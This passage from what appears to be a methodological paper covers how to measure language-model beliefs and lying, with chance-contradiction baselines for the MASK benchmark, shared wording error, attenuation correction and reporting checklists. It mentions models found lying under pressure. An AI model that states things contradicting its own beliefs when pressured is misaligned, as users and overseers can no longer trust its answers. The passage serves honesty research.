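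A better safeguard is to ask for the same kind of text without the pressure, such as a press statement with no reason to mislead, and count how often it contradicts the neutral answers. Only contradictions under pressure in excess of that baseline are evidence of lying. This control matters most for the ten-run score, which counts a single contradiction in ten runs as a lie. A model that contradicts itself by chance in 3 percent of runs would do so at least once in 26 percent of ten-run sets.

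Chance contradictions are unlikely to explain most of the lies that MASK found in the stronger models. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had been honest, its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of the cases marked as lies or honest answers. If it had admitted to lying every time, the agreement would have been about 67 percent, so its self-reports add some evidence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times.

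The same study finds that models with narrow additional training often do contradict themselves, including on questions about AI safety. Researchers train such models to show a behaviour they want to study. If one of these models contradicts an answer it gave a moment earlier, the researcher should check how often it does so without any incentive before calling the new answer a lie.

### Errors that belief and criterion share

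Measurement error can also make two measures seem to agree more than they do. Suppose a researcher uses the same wording of a proposition to ask a model for a probability and to offer it a bet. If that wording makes the proposition sound more plausible, both readings go up, and they agree partly because of the wording.

Take a belief reading and a criterion reading that each have a true-score variance of 1.00, a wording error of 0.50 and other error of 0.40. The true scores correlate at 0.30. If the wording error is identical in both readings and the other errors are independent, the observed correlation is

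(0.30 × 1.00 + 0.50) / (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 0.42.

With independently chosen wordings, it is

(0.30 × 1.00) / (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 0.16.

The correction for attenuation makes the first result less accurate. Both measures have a reliability of 0.53, so the correction raises 0.16 to the correct value, 0.30, but raises 0.42 to 0.80. Even if the true scores were unrelated, using one shared wording for both measures would produce a correlation of 0.26. Averaging over ten shared wordings, with one sample of each, would lower the 0.42 to 0.32.

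A researcher can measure the shared error by using several wordings for both measures and comparing every belief reading with every criterion reading. In this example, pairs with the same wording would correlate at 0.42 and pairs with different wordings at 0.16. The researcher should base the correction on the pairs with different wordings.

Earlier text in the conversation can have the same effect as shared wording. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without stating a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the answers for each case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probability answers and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same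 case.

Whether this shared variation is error depends on the claim. A researcher testing whether a model acts on the conclusion it has just reached should keep the reasoning the same. For a claim about what the model generally believes, the variation counts as error, and the researcher should ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues do. Their two prompts still share a description of the patient, which could affect both answers.

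### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claim about a model's beliefs if the report states:

- the exact model version, the dates of the measurements and the contexts the claim covers
- how the researchers chose the propositions
- every prompt, the answer format and the sampling settings, or for a probe the layer and training data
- how many wordings and samples went into each reading, and who wrote and checked the wordings
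- the reliability of the readings and of the criterion, with intervals, the standard deviations of the errors and true scores, and what varied between readings
- the observed result beside any corrected one, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities
- any wording, earlier conversation or judge model that the belief and the criterion share
- how many answers were refusals, unreadable or inconsistent, and the result with and without them
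- how far the readings moved when the evidence changed
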